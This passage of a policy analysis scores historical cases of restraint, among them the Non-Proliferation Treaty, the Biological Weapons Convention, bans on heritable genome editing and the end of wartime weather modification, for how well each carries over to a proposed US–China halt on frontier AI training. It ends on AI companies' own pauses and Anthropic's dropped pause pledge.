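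Improvement in algorithms is a good example of a genuine barrier. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the amount required has halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

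These times depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett reports estimates that the required computing power falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A factor of 3 gives about the same result as Carlsmith's estimate, but at a factor of 60, the project with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in about seven months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, though, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

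The difficulty of restricting research is a far more serious barrier to a thirty-year halt than to a two-year one. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years if it tightened its limits on computing power as algorithms improved. He thinks a halt lasting decades might fail because research is so hard to restrict.

### Scoring a failed attempt

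If restraint failed, the rater should score how far the causes of the failure are also present for AI. A high score is then discouraging, because the same causes could defeat an attempt to restrain AI.

Vermeer describes how American export controls on encryption failed to stop the spread of algorithms and software, which people could copy easily. The constitutional protection of free speech also cast doubt on the government's power to control such information. Companies and officials agreed on the rules at first, but the agreement broke down as security came into conflict with commerce.

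The next table uses rough weights to compare two AI policies the United States might adopt. One would ban publishing powerful models, so that nobody could download and run them. The other would limit how many advanced chips anyone may gather in one place.

| Cause of the failure | Weight | Match for a ban on publishing models | Match for a limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could copy what the government was trying to control | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
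| Security conflicted with commerce | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-speech law weakened the government's position | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The middle score for free speech reflects doubt about how courts would treat the contents of a model. Even if we changed it to 0, the ban on publication would still score 0.8. Vermeer accordingly advises policy-makers to be wary of any system that depends on controlling the spread of software. The encryption controls are much less relevant to limits on chips, which are physical objects. The low score for those limits means only that they wouldn't fail for all the same reasons, not that they would succeed.

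### Using a case that scores low

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* explains how a case with a low transferability score can still be useful. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defends them against critics who say the two technologies are too different. AI does differ from nuclear technology in many ways. It is software, private companies lead its development, it has uses throughout the economy, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

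The review agrees that these differences make it hard to copy nuclear policies directly, but it identifies three other uses for the comparison. First, nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country avoids rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the project. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but others reply that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that software changes faster than any such body could respond. Third, nuclear history makes bold ideas easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy set a precedent for people who now want to put AI's key resources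 under international control.

This is convincing for concepts and bold ideas, which don't depend on AI responding to restraint as nuclear weapons did, but less convincing for some of the warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if whatever made the plan fail is also present for AI, so that kind of warning depends on similar causes as much as a success story does. The review is more convincing when it says that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

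A rater can therefore keep a case that scores 0.1 as a source of ideas, but it shouldn't count for much as evidence that restraining AI is feasible. The review also cites warnings from Ord, that history can't be rerun without a particular cause, and from Zaidi and Dafoe, about drawing lessons from a single case. Both warnings apply to the formula's weights, so a rater who is unsure of the weights should try several sets and report the resulting range.

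### AI's relevant features in 2026

To fill in the matches, the rater needs a description of AI as it is now. Its dependence on a few suppliers is the feature that most favours restraint. Barnett notes that a handful of companies supply the special memory and the lithography machines that chip factories need, and that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without being noticed. For a halt that works by controlling chips, "few producers" deserves a match of 1.

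Financial incentives mostly work against restraining AI. AI already earns revenue, so a past case that depended on high costs and distant profits will get a match near 0. Barnett adds that investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and that AI companies lobby against regulation. Harrison points out that frontier AI has no obvious substitute like the chemicals that replaced CFCs. But Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems, as Europeans kept importing GM products they chose not to grow. If substitutes were a cause of past restraint, this continued access might justify a match of 0.5.

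The United States and China are the leading AI developers and also the most powerful states. An agreement between them could cover most frontier AI development, and each might bring in its allies. But they also have the most to lose if the other cheats. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

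Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Barnett, the largest of the leading ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A halt could stop developers from training newer models, but it couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B already exceed the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

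Research on algorithms is much easier to hide than a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, which uses a great deal of power. Carlsmith worries that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening. Even in a known data centre, inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use, even though both run on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose permitted and forbidden uses were hard to tell apart, so better monitoring of chips could matter a great deal.

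The last feature is how much harm one breach could do. When researchers in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene with an uncertified plasmid, nothing terrible followed and the rules survived. Barnett argues that a breach of AI restraint would be far more dangerous. A model that could cause a catastrophe, or help build another that could, might run on a few chips once trained. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

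If Barnett is right, a level of compliance that was adequate for recombinant DNA could be disastrous for AI. People still disagree about how likely a breach is to be that serious. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. Raters who disagree about this should probably still list the risk of a disastrous breach as a barrier and note how likely they think it is.

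### Why the scores expire

A past case's transferability can change as AI changes. Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He thinks five would be almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The table lists some of these developments that would affect the matches above.

| What a score may rely on | What could change it | How hard it would be to reverse |
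|---|---|---|
| Governments can find most AI chips | Smuggling, stockpiling and sales to many small buyers | Difficult |
| Few factories make the chips | More countries get the equipment, or someone invents a simpler process | Difficult |
| Training needs one large group of chips | Developers learn to spread training across many small sites | Difficult |
| Training needs a lot of computing power | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
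| No catastrophically dangerous model exists | Somebody trains or publishes one | Almost impossible |
| Society can manage without more powerful AI | People, companies and armed forces come to depend on its progress | Difficult |
| Rivals are willing to accept inspections | Distrust makes inspections politically unacceptable | Reversible |

All but one of the reversible developments are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a lack of will to punish violations. The exception is the discovery of ways to cheat chip monitoring. Most of the technical changes would be difficult or almost impossible to undo. If a government waits for public opinion to shift, chips may therefore have spread too widely to control by the time the public supports restraint.

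Some of these developments also make others worse. For example, better algorithms do more damage if there are many untracked chips to run them on. The formula does not account for such combinations, so the score may be too high when several matches are weakening at once.

Transferability can also rise. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives, and that AI itself may help with monitoring. An accident might also supply a cause of restraint that is missing today. Barnett's fifteen developments are all ways of losing the ability to restrain AI, so a rater who used only his list would miss changes that make restraint easier.

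Barnett warns that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Waiting for a dramatic event before reviewing a score is therefore risky. A reasonable rule is to date every transferability score, write down the facts behind each match, and review the score at least once a year. The rater should also review it after any major change in the chip supply, the capabilities of open-weight models, or relations between the United States and China. In the invented example of the abandoned weapon, "few companies could build it" had a match of 1. If many more companies became able to build advanced AI and the match fell to 0.5, the score would drop from 0.35 to 0.25.

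## Four historical cases scored from start to finish

All four cases get a transferability score for the same form of AI restraint, as of October 2026. The United States and China would agree to a ten-year ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would check both countries, and the two governments would press all others to join. The weights, matches and causal shares are one rater's judgements, and another careful rater would change some of them.

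### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time and nine have them today, although dozens have the money and skill to build them, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire any and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, only three of today's nine nuclear states acquired their weapons after the treaty took effect.

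Restraint in acquiring nuclear weapons is a different case from restraint in using them. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands. Non-use therefore scores only 1 for stage. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the non-use, and it also gave both countries a reason to keep building. An AI halt has to stop development, so decisions not to acquire nuclear weapons are much better evidence. Anyone who still wants to score non-use would do better to score particular decisions, such as the American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea.

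Sweden gave up nuclear weapons that it could have built. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) finds that by 1968 the country could have produced them within a few years. This estimate is more cautious than Harrison's claim that Sweden had the capability by the late 1950s, and it seems more reliable because Jonter studied the technical preparations. Sweden signed the NPT as a non-nuclear state on 19 August 1968, and *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) treats the signing as its public promise not to acquire the bomb.

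The decision scores 3 for stage, because Sweden had done years of research but stopped short of production. It scores 0 for coverage, because it bound no other country. Duration scores 4+. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, dates the decision to 1972 and calls it more of a moratorium than an eternal ban, but it has lasted more than fifty years from either date. Temptation scores 2, because the government had come to doubt that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Compliance scores 4, because international inspectors have had access to Sweden's nuclear sites. The total is 13.

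Harrison describes the cost, public opposition and risk of a party split. Jonter's 2010 study adds American pressure and growing norms against proliferation. Keeping the option of a bomb open also interfered with Sweden's plans for civilian nuclear power. Wennstrom, writing in the Spectator, also mentions an American promise of nuclear protection. A causal share of 10–40 percentage points seems reasonable for that promise, because it gave Sweden a substitute for its own bomb and so removed much of the military argument for building one, but the party would have been divided anyway.

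When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Kazakhstan inherited 104 intercontinental missiles and 40 bombers, with about 1,410 warheads. NTI's *Kazakhstan Nuclear Overview* ranks this as the fourth-largest arsenal in the world. Giving it up was a smaller sacrifice than its size suggests, because Russian forces had kept operational control of the weapons throughout, according to FAS's *Kazakhstan Special Weapons*. Kazakhstan could neither launch them nor stop Moscow from launching them. Its president talked in 1992 of keeping them for a while, but he committed the country to a non-nuclear future in meetings with President George H. W. Bush that May, according to the National Security Archive (2015). The last warheads left for Russia in the spring of 1995.

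Kazakhstan therefore scores only 1 for temptation. It scores 2 for stage, 0 for coverage, 3+ for duration and 4 for compliance, for a total of 10. The temptation score would rise if records showed that Kazakh officials expected to gain control of the warheads within a few years.

American diplomacy, money and technical help probably had a causal share of 20–50 points in Kazakhstan. The range isn't higher because Russia also wanted the weapons back and already controlled them. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) tested the common ways of discouraging nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2012. Lasting commitments to cooperation were the most effective way to get states to reverse course, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding programmes up. Kazakhstan fits this finding. An AI halt would be a harder bargain, though, because the country offering cooperation would have to stop too,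 whereas the United States kept its own arsenal.

### The measured effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty covers many more countries than either example, so it is the best nuclear case to compare with an international halt. It scores 3 for stage because members may do nuclear research and run reactors but may not make weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the five leading nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so it scores 3 for coverage rather than 4. It scores 4+ for duration.

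Temptation scores 2, a rough average across members, because some had no use for a bomb while others faced enemies that might have destroyed them. Compliance scores 3. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all pursued forbidden work while they were members, which is enough for some raters to give a 2. But they are five of more than 180 countries that made the promise, and inspections provide some independent evidence about the others. The total is 15.

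The high total doesn't show that the treaty caused the restraint. States choose whether to join, and those that don't want nuclear weapons have good reason to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. The first never wanted a bomb and gives up nothing. The second wanted one but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of punishment then held it back. In the third, a new government wants a bomb and regrets that its predecessor joined. All three look the same in the data, because any country that wants a bomb will pretend it doesn't.

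In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its other characteristics. They then matched members with similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of a country doing so in any one year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

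That is a fall of more than four-fifths, but the causal share is only 5.5 percentage points, because 93.35% of the countries outside the treaty were holding back anyway. The causal share also depends on the length of the period. If each year were independent of the last, about 25% of countries outside the treaty would go twenty years without pursuing a bomb, compared with 80% of those inside, and the causal share would be about 54 points. If the same few countries wanted a bomb every year, it would stay at 5.5 points. The true figure is presumably in between, because nuclear programmes last for years but governments and their enemies change.

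CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that it fully solves the problem. Matching can account only for factors that researchers can observe, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu report that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. CSIS agrees that the evidence is strong if the effects of hidden factors are small, but thinks statistical methods may be unable to settle the question. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

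Many political scientists explain nuclear restraint by alliances, pressure from great powers, access to technology, the domestic economy and national identity. Most such accounts treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal, according to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation. Sceptics add that the treaty has no means of enforcement and that a state whose survival is in danger will ignore it.

The reply is that inspections tell other countries when to act. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* stresses that the UN Security Council can punish a violation only once somebody has detected it. CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections, and that North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. The most important effect of inspections may also be to deter governments from ever starting a programme. This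 is a fair point, but we can't tell how many governments were deterred, because they left no programmes to count.

Sanctions raise a similar difficulty. Governments that depend on American trade and protection have good reason not to provoke them. Since the late 1970s only isolated governments have pursued nuclear weapons, and they are the least likely to give in to sanctions. Sanctions can therefore look useless when imposed, even if the threat of them has deterred many other governments.

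For a capable country over twenty years, 5–40 points seems a sensible range for the treaty's causal share. Programmes persist from year to year, and some members probably joined only because they had already decided against a bomb, so the top of the range is below 54.

### Carrying the nuclear case over to AI

| Cause of nuclear restraint | Weight | Match with an AI halt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
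| Allies offered protection, so a country didn't need its own bomb | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Many governments saw little use in a bomb | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors might catch a cheat, and others might punish it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A few suppliers controlled the materials and equipment | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.3 |

The first match is 0 because the halt depends on the United States and China, and nobody can guarantee their protection in return for stopping. This problem did not arise under the treaty, which let the leading powers keep what they had. The match would be higher for a small country, which might accept American or Chinese protection in return for staying out of AI development.

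Inspection gets 0.5 because the tools exist mostly as proposals. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe what a working halt would need. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much computing they could do, or would stop working without a renewed licence. A global register would record who owned them, and sellers would have to vet their customers. Auditors would review usage logs and supply chains. Al Ramiah and colleagues want all of these together, because people ignore rules that nobody enforces and may secretly evade enforcement if nobody checks. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and do not assume that governments want it.

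Other reasonable weights give totals between about 0.15 and 0.4. Giving the first two causes 0.4 each and the last two 0.1 each produces the lower total. Reducing the first two to 0.2 and raising inspection to 0.4 produces the higher one.

At least two barriers should be listed beside the score. Once a country can destroy an attacker after suffering a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. A study of early nuclear diplomacy in AI Safety Fundamentals finds no obvious point at which AI's strategic value levels off in the same way. A country that had agreed to stop would therefore always have more to gain by continuing.

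The other barrier is that there might not be time to fix an AI inspection system after it fails. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it next to buildings that inspectors visited. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The agency then claimed broader rights to look for hidden sites, and 133 countries have since concluded a protocol that strengthens inspections. There was time for these changes because Iraq hadn't finished building a weapon.

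Cabinet papers from the countries that joined the treaty could change the nuclear score more than anything else. If they showed that several governments had dropped serious plans because they feared inspectors, inspection would deserve a much larger weight and the temptation score would rise, but both the weight and the score would fall if hardly any government had wanted a bomb.

### Biological weapons

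The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited the country to defensive research, and it destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

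The Soviet Union was among the convention's first members, and it greatly expanded its secret programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

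The American renunciation scores 3 for stage, because it ended development but allowed research on defence. Coverage is 0, because only one country made the decision, and duration is 4+. Temptation is 1, because germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much weaker countries to copy, so the United States had something to gain from discouraging them everywhere. Compliance is 3. There is no sign that the United States resumed an offensive programme, but in 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, and nobody inspects American laboratories for compliance with the convention. The total is 11.

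Low military value probably had a causal share of 40–70 points in Nixon's decision. Protests over chemical weapons in Vietnam made the decision popular, but it is hard to imagine him giving up a weapon his generals considered decisive.

The convention itself scores 3 for stage, 4 for coverage, 4+ for duration, 1 for temptation and 1 for compliance. Most members seem to have kept their promise, which would suggest a 2 for compliance, but one of the two most capable members ran an enormous forbidden programme and nobody can verify whether the others complied. The total of 13 looks high for a treaty that one superpower ignored, because coverage and duration measure the promise, which was broad and long-lasting. If we take the Soviet Union alone as the decider, compliance is 0 and the case gets no total.

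This case has two outcomes to carry over to AI, the restraint of most members and the Soviet breach. For the restraint, low military value might get a weight of 0.6, the availability of nuclear weapons as an alternative 0.2, and disgust at spreading disease 0.2. AI has great military value, and neither the United States nor China has another weapon that clearly makes up for lacking it, so the first two matches are 0. Public fear of AI might justify a match of 0.5 for the third, which gives a score of 0.1. The Soviet Union evidently thought germ weapons worth having and did not hold back, which is some evidence that low military value was necessary for restraint. The cap for a missing necessary cause then reduces the score to 0.

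The breach carries over much better.

| Cause of the Soviet breach | Weight | Match with an AI halt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody inspected | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden work looked like permitted work | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Each side suspected the other of cheating | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.8 |

The same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. The Americans had ended their weapons program, but nobody could check their announcement, so it did little to reassure the Soviets. Many Soviet scientists assumed that the program had continued.

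If the halt had inspections that both sides trusted, the first match would fall to 0 and the total to 0.6. But inspections might not have saved the biological convention, because Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a treaty that included them, or hidden their weapons work as Iraq later hid its nuclear programme. A causal share of 10–40 points for the lack of inspection allows for both possibilities. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors could expose commercial secrets and biodefence work without catching determined cheats. This is close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and AI companies would have similar secrets to protect.

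Restraint would be easier to verify for AI than for biological weapons in one respect, because a frontier data centre is hard to hide, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary research institute. The most obvious barrier to restraining AI is commercial demand. Companies earn billions from selling AI to the public, but no Soviet or American company did so with biological weapons.

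It would help most to know when and why Soviet leaders decided to cheat. If they decided before signing, better inspections could have caught them but not changed that decision. If they expanded the programme because they believed the Americans were cheating, suspicion deserves more weight as a cause, and an AI halt would depend even more on each side being able to prove that it is complying.

### Heritable human genome editing

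Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child and later generations inherit the change. CRISPR made editing cheap and fairly precise from 2012, and Chinese researchers reported editing human embryos in the laboratory in 2015. By then many countries had laws against starting a pregnancy with an altered embryo. A 1997 European treaty forbids heritable changes, although some countries, including Britain and Germany, never joined it. Since the end of 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials, through a clause it must renew with each budget. By 2020 more than 70 countries prohibited the procedure and none expressly permitted it.

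In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did, but the penalties were unclear. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

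A group of scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium in 2019, and in May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for one lasting ten years. Commercial interest was also growing. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said that year that they wanted to develop embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both presented the work as a way to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive said it would first research whether editing could be safe.

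The case scores 2 for stage because scientists in several countries may edit embryos in the laboratory but may not use them to start a pregnancy. Coverage is 3, since the leading countries forbid or block such pregnancies but some others have no clear rule. Duration is 2+, counting from the first edited embryos in 2015. He Jiankui's experiment lowers the compliance score but not the duration score, because the bans remained in force after he broke them.

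Temptation scores 1 because the decision rests mostly with governments, which give up little by holding back, and because parents can usually avoid passing on a disease by screening embryos instead of editing them. Compliance scores 3 because there is one known experiment. That score might be too high, since colleagues who knew about He's work kept quiet before it became public. The total is 11.

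The main cause of restraint is probably that embryo editing isn't reliable enough. It can cut the wrong part of the genome or change only some of an embryo's cells, and most doctors won't take that risk with a healthy child. The causal share of unreliability might be 30–60 points. For transferability, unreliability gets a weight of 0.4 and a match of 0, because unreliable AI systems are already selling well. Embryo screening, moral opposition and laws that work through clinics each get a weight of 0.2 and a match of 0.5, because all three have partial equivalents for AI. Like screening, existing AI systems give people an alternative they could keep using. Many people fear more powerful systems, and a government can punish a company within its borders but not one that moves abroad. The transferability score is 0.3.

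Reproductive cloning is a good comparison because it provoked similar disgust but has had no known breach. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned attempts to clone a person. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, though many members voted against it or abstained. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof.

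Cloning scores 2 for stage, because some countries let scientists clone embryos for research, and 3 for coverage. Duration is 3+ if we count from Dolly, but 2+ if we count from 2018, when Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method, which made human cloning look much more feasible. Temptation is 1 and compliance is 3. The total is 12, or 11 with the later date.

The United States has no federal law that specifically forbids reproductive cloning, yet no cloned baby has been confirmed there. This suggests laws matter less than the lack of demand. Hardly anyone needs a clone to have a healthy child, whereas gene editing might prevent diseases that some couples carry. A causal share of 30–60 points for weak demand seems reasonable. Of the three causes considered here, weak demand, technical difficulty and moral opposition, only moral opposition is partly present for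 AI. If their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and moral opposition counts as half present, the score is 0.15.

Rivalry between states is the most serious barrier for AI in both comparisons. No government expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage within a few years by editing or cloning babies, so each country can keep its own ban whatever others do. The harm from He's experiment was also limited to a few families, and the bans survived.

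The score for genome editing depends mostly on whether somebody makes it safe. Nobody can tell how much of the restraint comes from principle and how much from fear of a botched experiment. If the procedure became as reliable as ordinary IVF and most countries still refused it, we would give less weight to unreliability as an explanation, and the case would be much more encouraging for AI. If clinics instead began offering it within a year or two, the bans would look like a delay while the technology matured. The start-ups may therefore provide better evidence than the past decade has, whatever the outcome.

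### Weather modification in war

From March 1967 the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply trails. The programme is usually known as Operation Popeye. Aircraft flew about 2,600 missions and released silver or lead iodide, which helps water in a cloud freeze and fall. Military analysts thought rainfall rose in some places, but nobody could say how much rain would have fallen without the seeding.

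Maas credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era weather control. Harrison says the programme stopped two days after a journalist exposed it. We can test both accounts against the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1967 | Regular cloud-seeding missions begin |
| March 1971 | The columnist Jack Anderson reports that the military is making rain over the trails |
| 3 July 1972 | Seymour Hersh describes the programme in the *New York Times* |
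| 5 July 1972 | The missions end |
| July 1973 | The US Senate calls for a treaty |
| May 1977 | A convention against hostile environmental modification opens for signature |
| October 1978 | The convention takes effect |

The convention can't have caused the halt, because it opened for signature almost five years later and governments weren't negotiating one in July 1972. The order of events fits the opposite account better, since the revelations helped persuade senators to ask for a treaty. Maas could still be right that the convention has kept the programme from returning since 1978, but that is a separate claim.

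Harrison's account fits the dates much better, but the two-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missions had continued for almost sixteen months after Anderson first exposed the programme. Perhaps Hersh's longer report in a leading newspaper was harder to ignore, or Congress was paying more attention by 1972. The Air Force may also have been about to stop anyway, because the United States was withdrawing from the war. But early July falls in the rainy season, when the missions had the most clouds to work with, so it would have been an odd time for a routine ending. A causal share of 20–50 points for press exposure seems about right.

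The American halt scores 1 for stage, because it ended the use of the technique but not research on it. Coverage is 0, duration 4+ and temptation 1. Compliance is 3, because nobody has found a later American programme, although there are no inspections for one. The total is 9.

The convention also gets 1 for stage. It bans hostile use of techniques whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but it does not ban research or development, and hostile use with smaller effects may be legal. In the passages that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, Scharre lists it among complete bans on weapons, which he says have fared better than rules about how to use them. That classification is questionable, because the convention is itself a rule about use. It scores 3 for coverage, because the United States, Russia and China have joined but many other countries haven't. With 4+ for duration, 1 for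 temptation and 3 for compliance, its total is 12.

Scharre gives a more helpful explanation of why such a ban can succeed. When nobody knows how useful a new weapon will be, states may prefer not to risk an arms race over it. Weather modification fits this explanation well, because even the people running Popeye couldn't show that it worked. Doubtful military value probably had a causal share of 40–70 points in states' willingness to accept the convention and leave the technique alone.

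For transferability, doubtful value gets a weight of 0.6, the small number of officials with a stake in the programme 0.2, and fear of public embarrassment 0.2. There is little doubt about AI's value, and many officials, investors and companies have a stake in it. Only fear of embarrassment applies to AI, and only partly, so the score is 0.1. A cap is less justified here than for biological weapons, because no state that valued weather weapons highly has tested the ban.

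Rivalry between states is again a barrier, and so is AI's usefulness outside war, which would leave every army with the means to resume. The order that ended the missions, and the record of the discussions behind it, could change the score most. If commanders had been reporting excellent results and civilians stopped the missions out of embarrassment, temptation might rise to 2 or 3, and the case would show that publicity can end a valued military programme. If the commanders had already lost interest, the case would show very little.

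### The four cases compared

The plus signs are current as of October 2026. Decisions by a single country get no separate transferability score, because the AI restraint considered here is international.

| Case | Stage | Coverage | Duration | Temptation | Compliance | Total | Largest or best-studied cause, with its causal share in points | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden gives up its nuclear programme | 3 | 0 | 4+ | 2 | 4 | 13 | American protection, 10–40 | – |
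| Kazakhstan gives up inherited nuclear weapons | 2 | 0 | 3+ | 1 | 4 | 10 | American diplomacy and help, 20–50 | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 | 3 | 4+ | 2 | 3 | 15 | The treaty itself, 5–40 | 0.3 |
| The United States renounces biological weapons | 3 | 0 | 4+ | 1 | 3 | 11 | Low military value, 40–70 | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 | 4 | 4+ | 1 | 1 | 13 | For the Soviet breach, lack of inspection, 10–40 | 0.1, or 0 with the cap; for the Soviet breach, 0.8 |
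| Heritable genome editing | 2 | 3 | 2+ | 1 | 3 | 11 | Unreliable technique, 30–60 | 0.3 |
| Reproductive cloning | 2 | 3 | 3+ | 1 | 3 | 12 | Weak demand, 30–60 | 0.15 |
| The United States ends weather modification in war | 1 | 0 | 4+ | 1 | 3 | 9 | Press exposure, 20–50 | – |
| Environmental modification convention | 1 | 3 | 4+ | 1 | 3 | 12 | Doubtful military value, 40–70 | 0.1 |

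## Pauses inside AI development scored the same way

AI companies have also held back some of their own work. Comparing these pauses with a larger halt takes less guesswork than comparing AI with nuclear or biological weapons, because a larger halt would have to deal with the same developers, chips, profits and rivals. A pause at one AI company is therefore very good evidence about whether another company could do the same. It is much weaker evidence about an international halt, because the pauses so far have lasted days or weeks, bound one company at a time and left most of that company's work running.

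### An open letter and a dropped pledge

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

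No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. OpenAI came closest to complying. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to its request. If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in those months, it gave up nothing. The letter scores 0 for stage, so it gets no total.

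That September, Anthropic made a promise of its own, to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues in its new policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

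The pledge lasted almost two and a half years and is not known to have stopped any training run. It only attached a condition to the work, so it also scores 0 for stage. It is more useful as a failed attempt, because Anthropic gave its reason for ending the pledge in writing, which was what rivals might do. That cause is fully present for any other AI company considering the same promise alone. It would matter less under an agreement that also bound the rivals, which is roughly what Anthropic argued in June 2026. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic described a pause by one laboratory as far less useful than a joint, verified pause across several countries.

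### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

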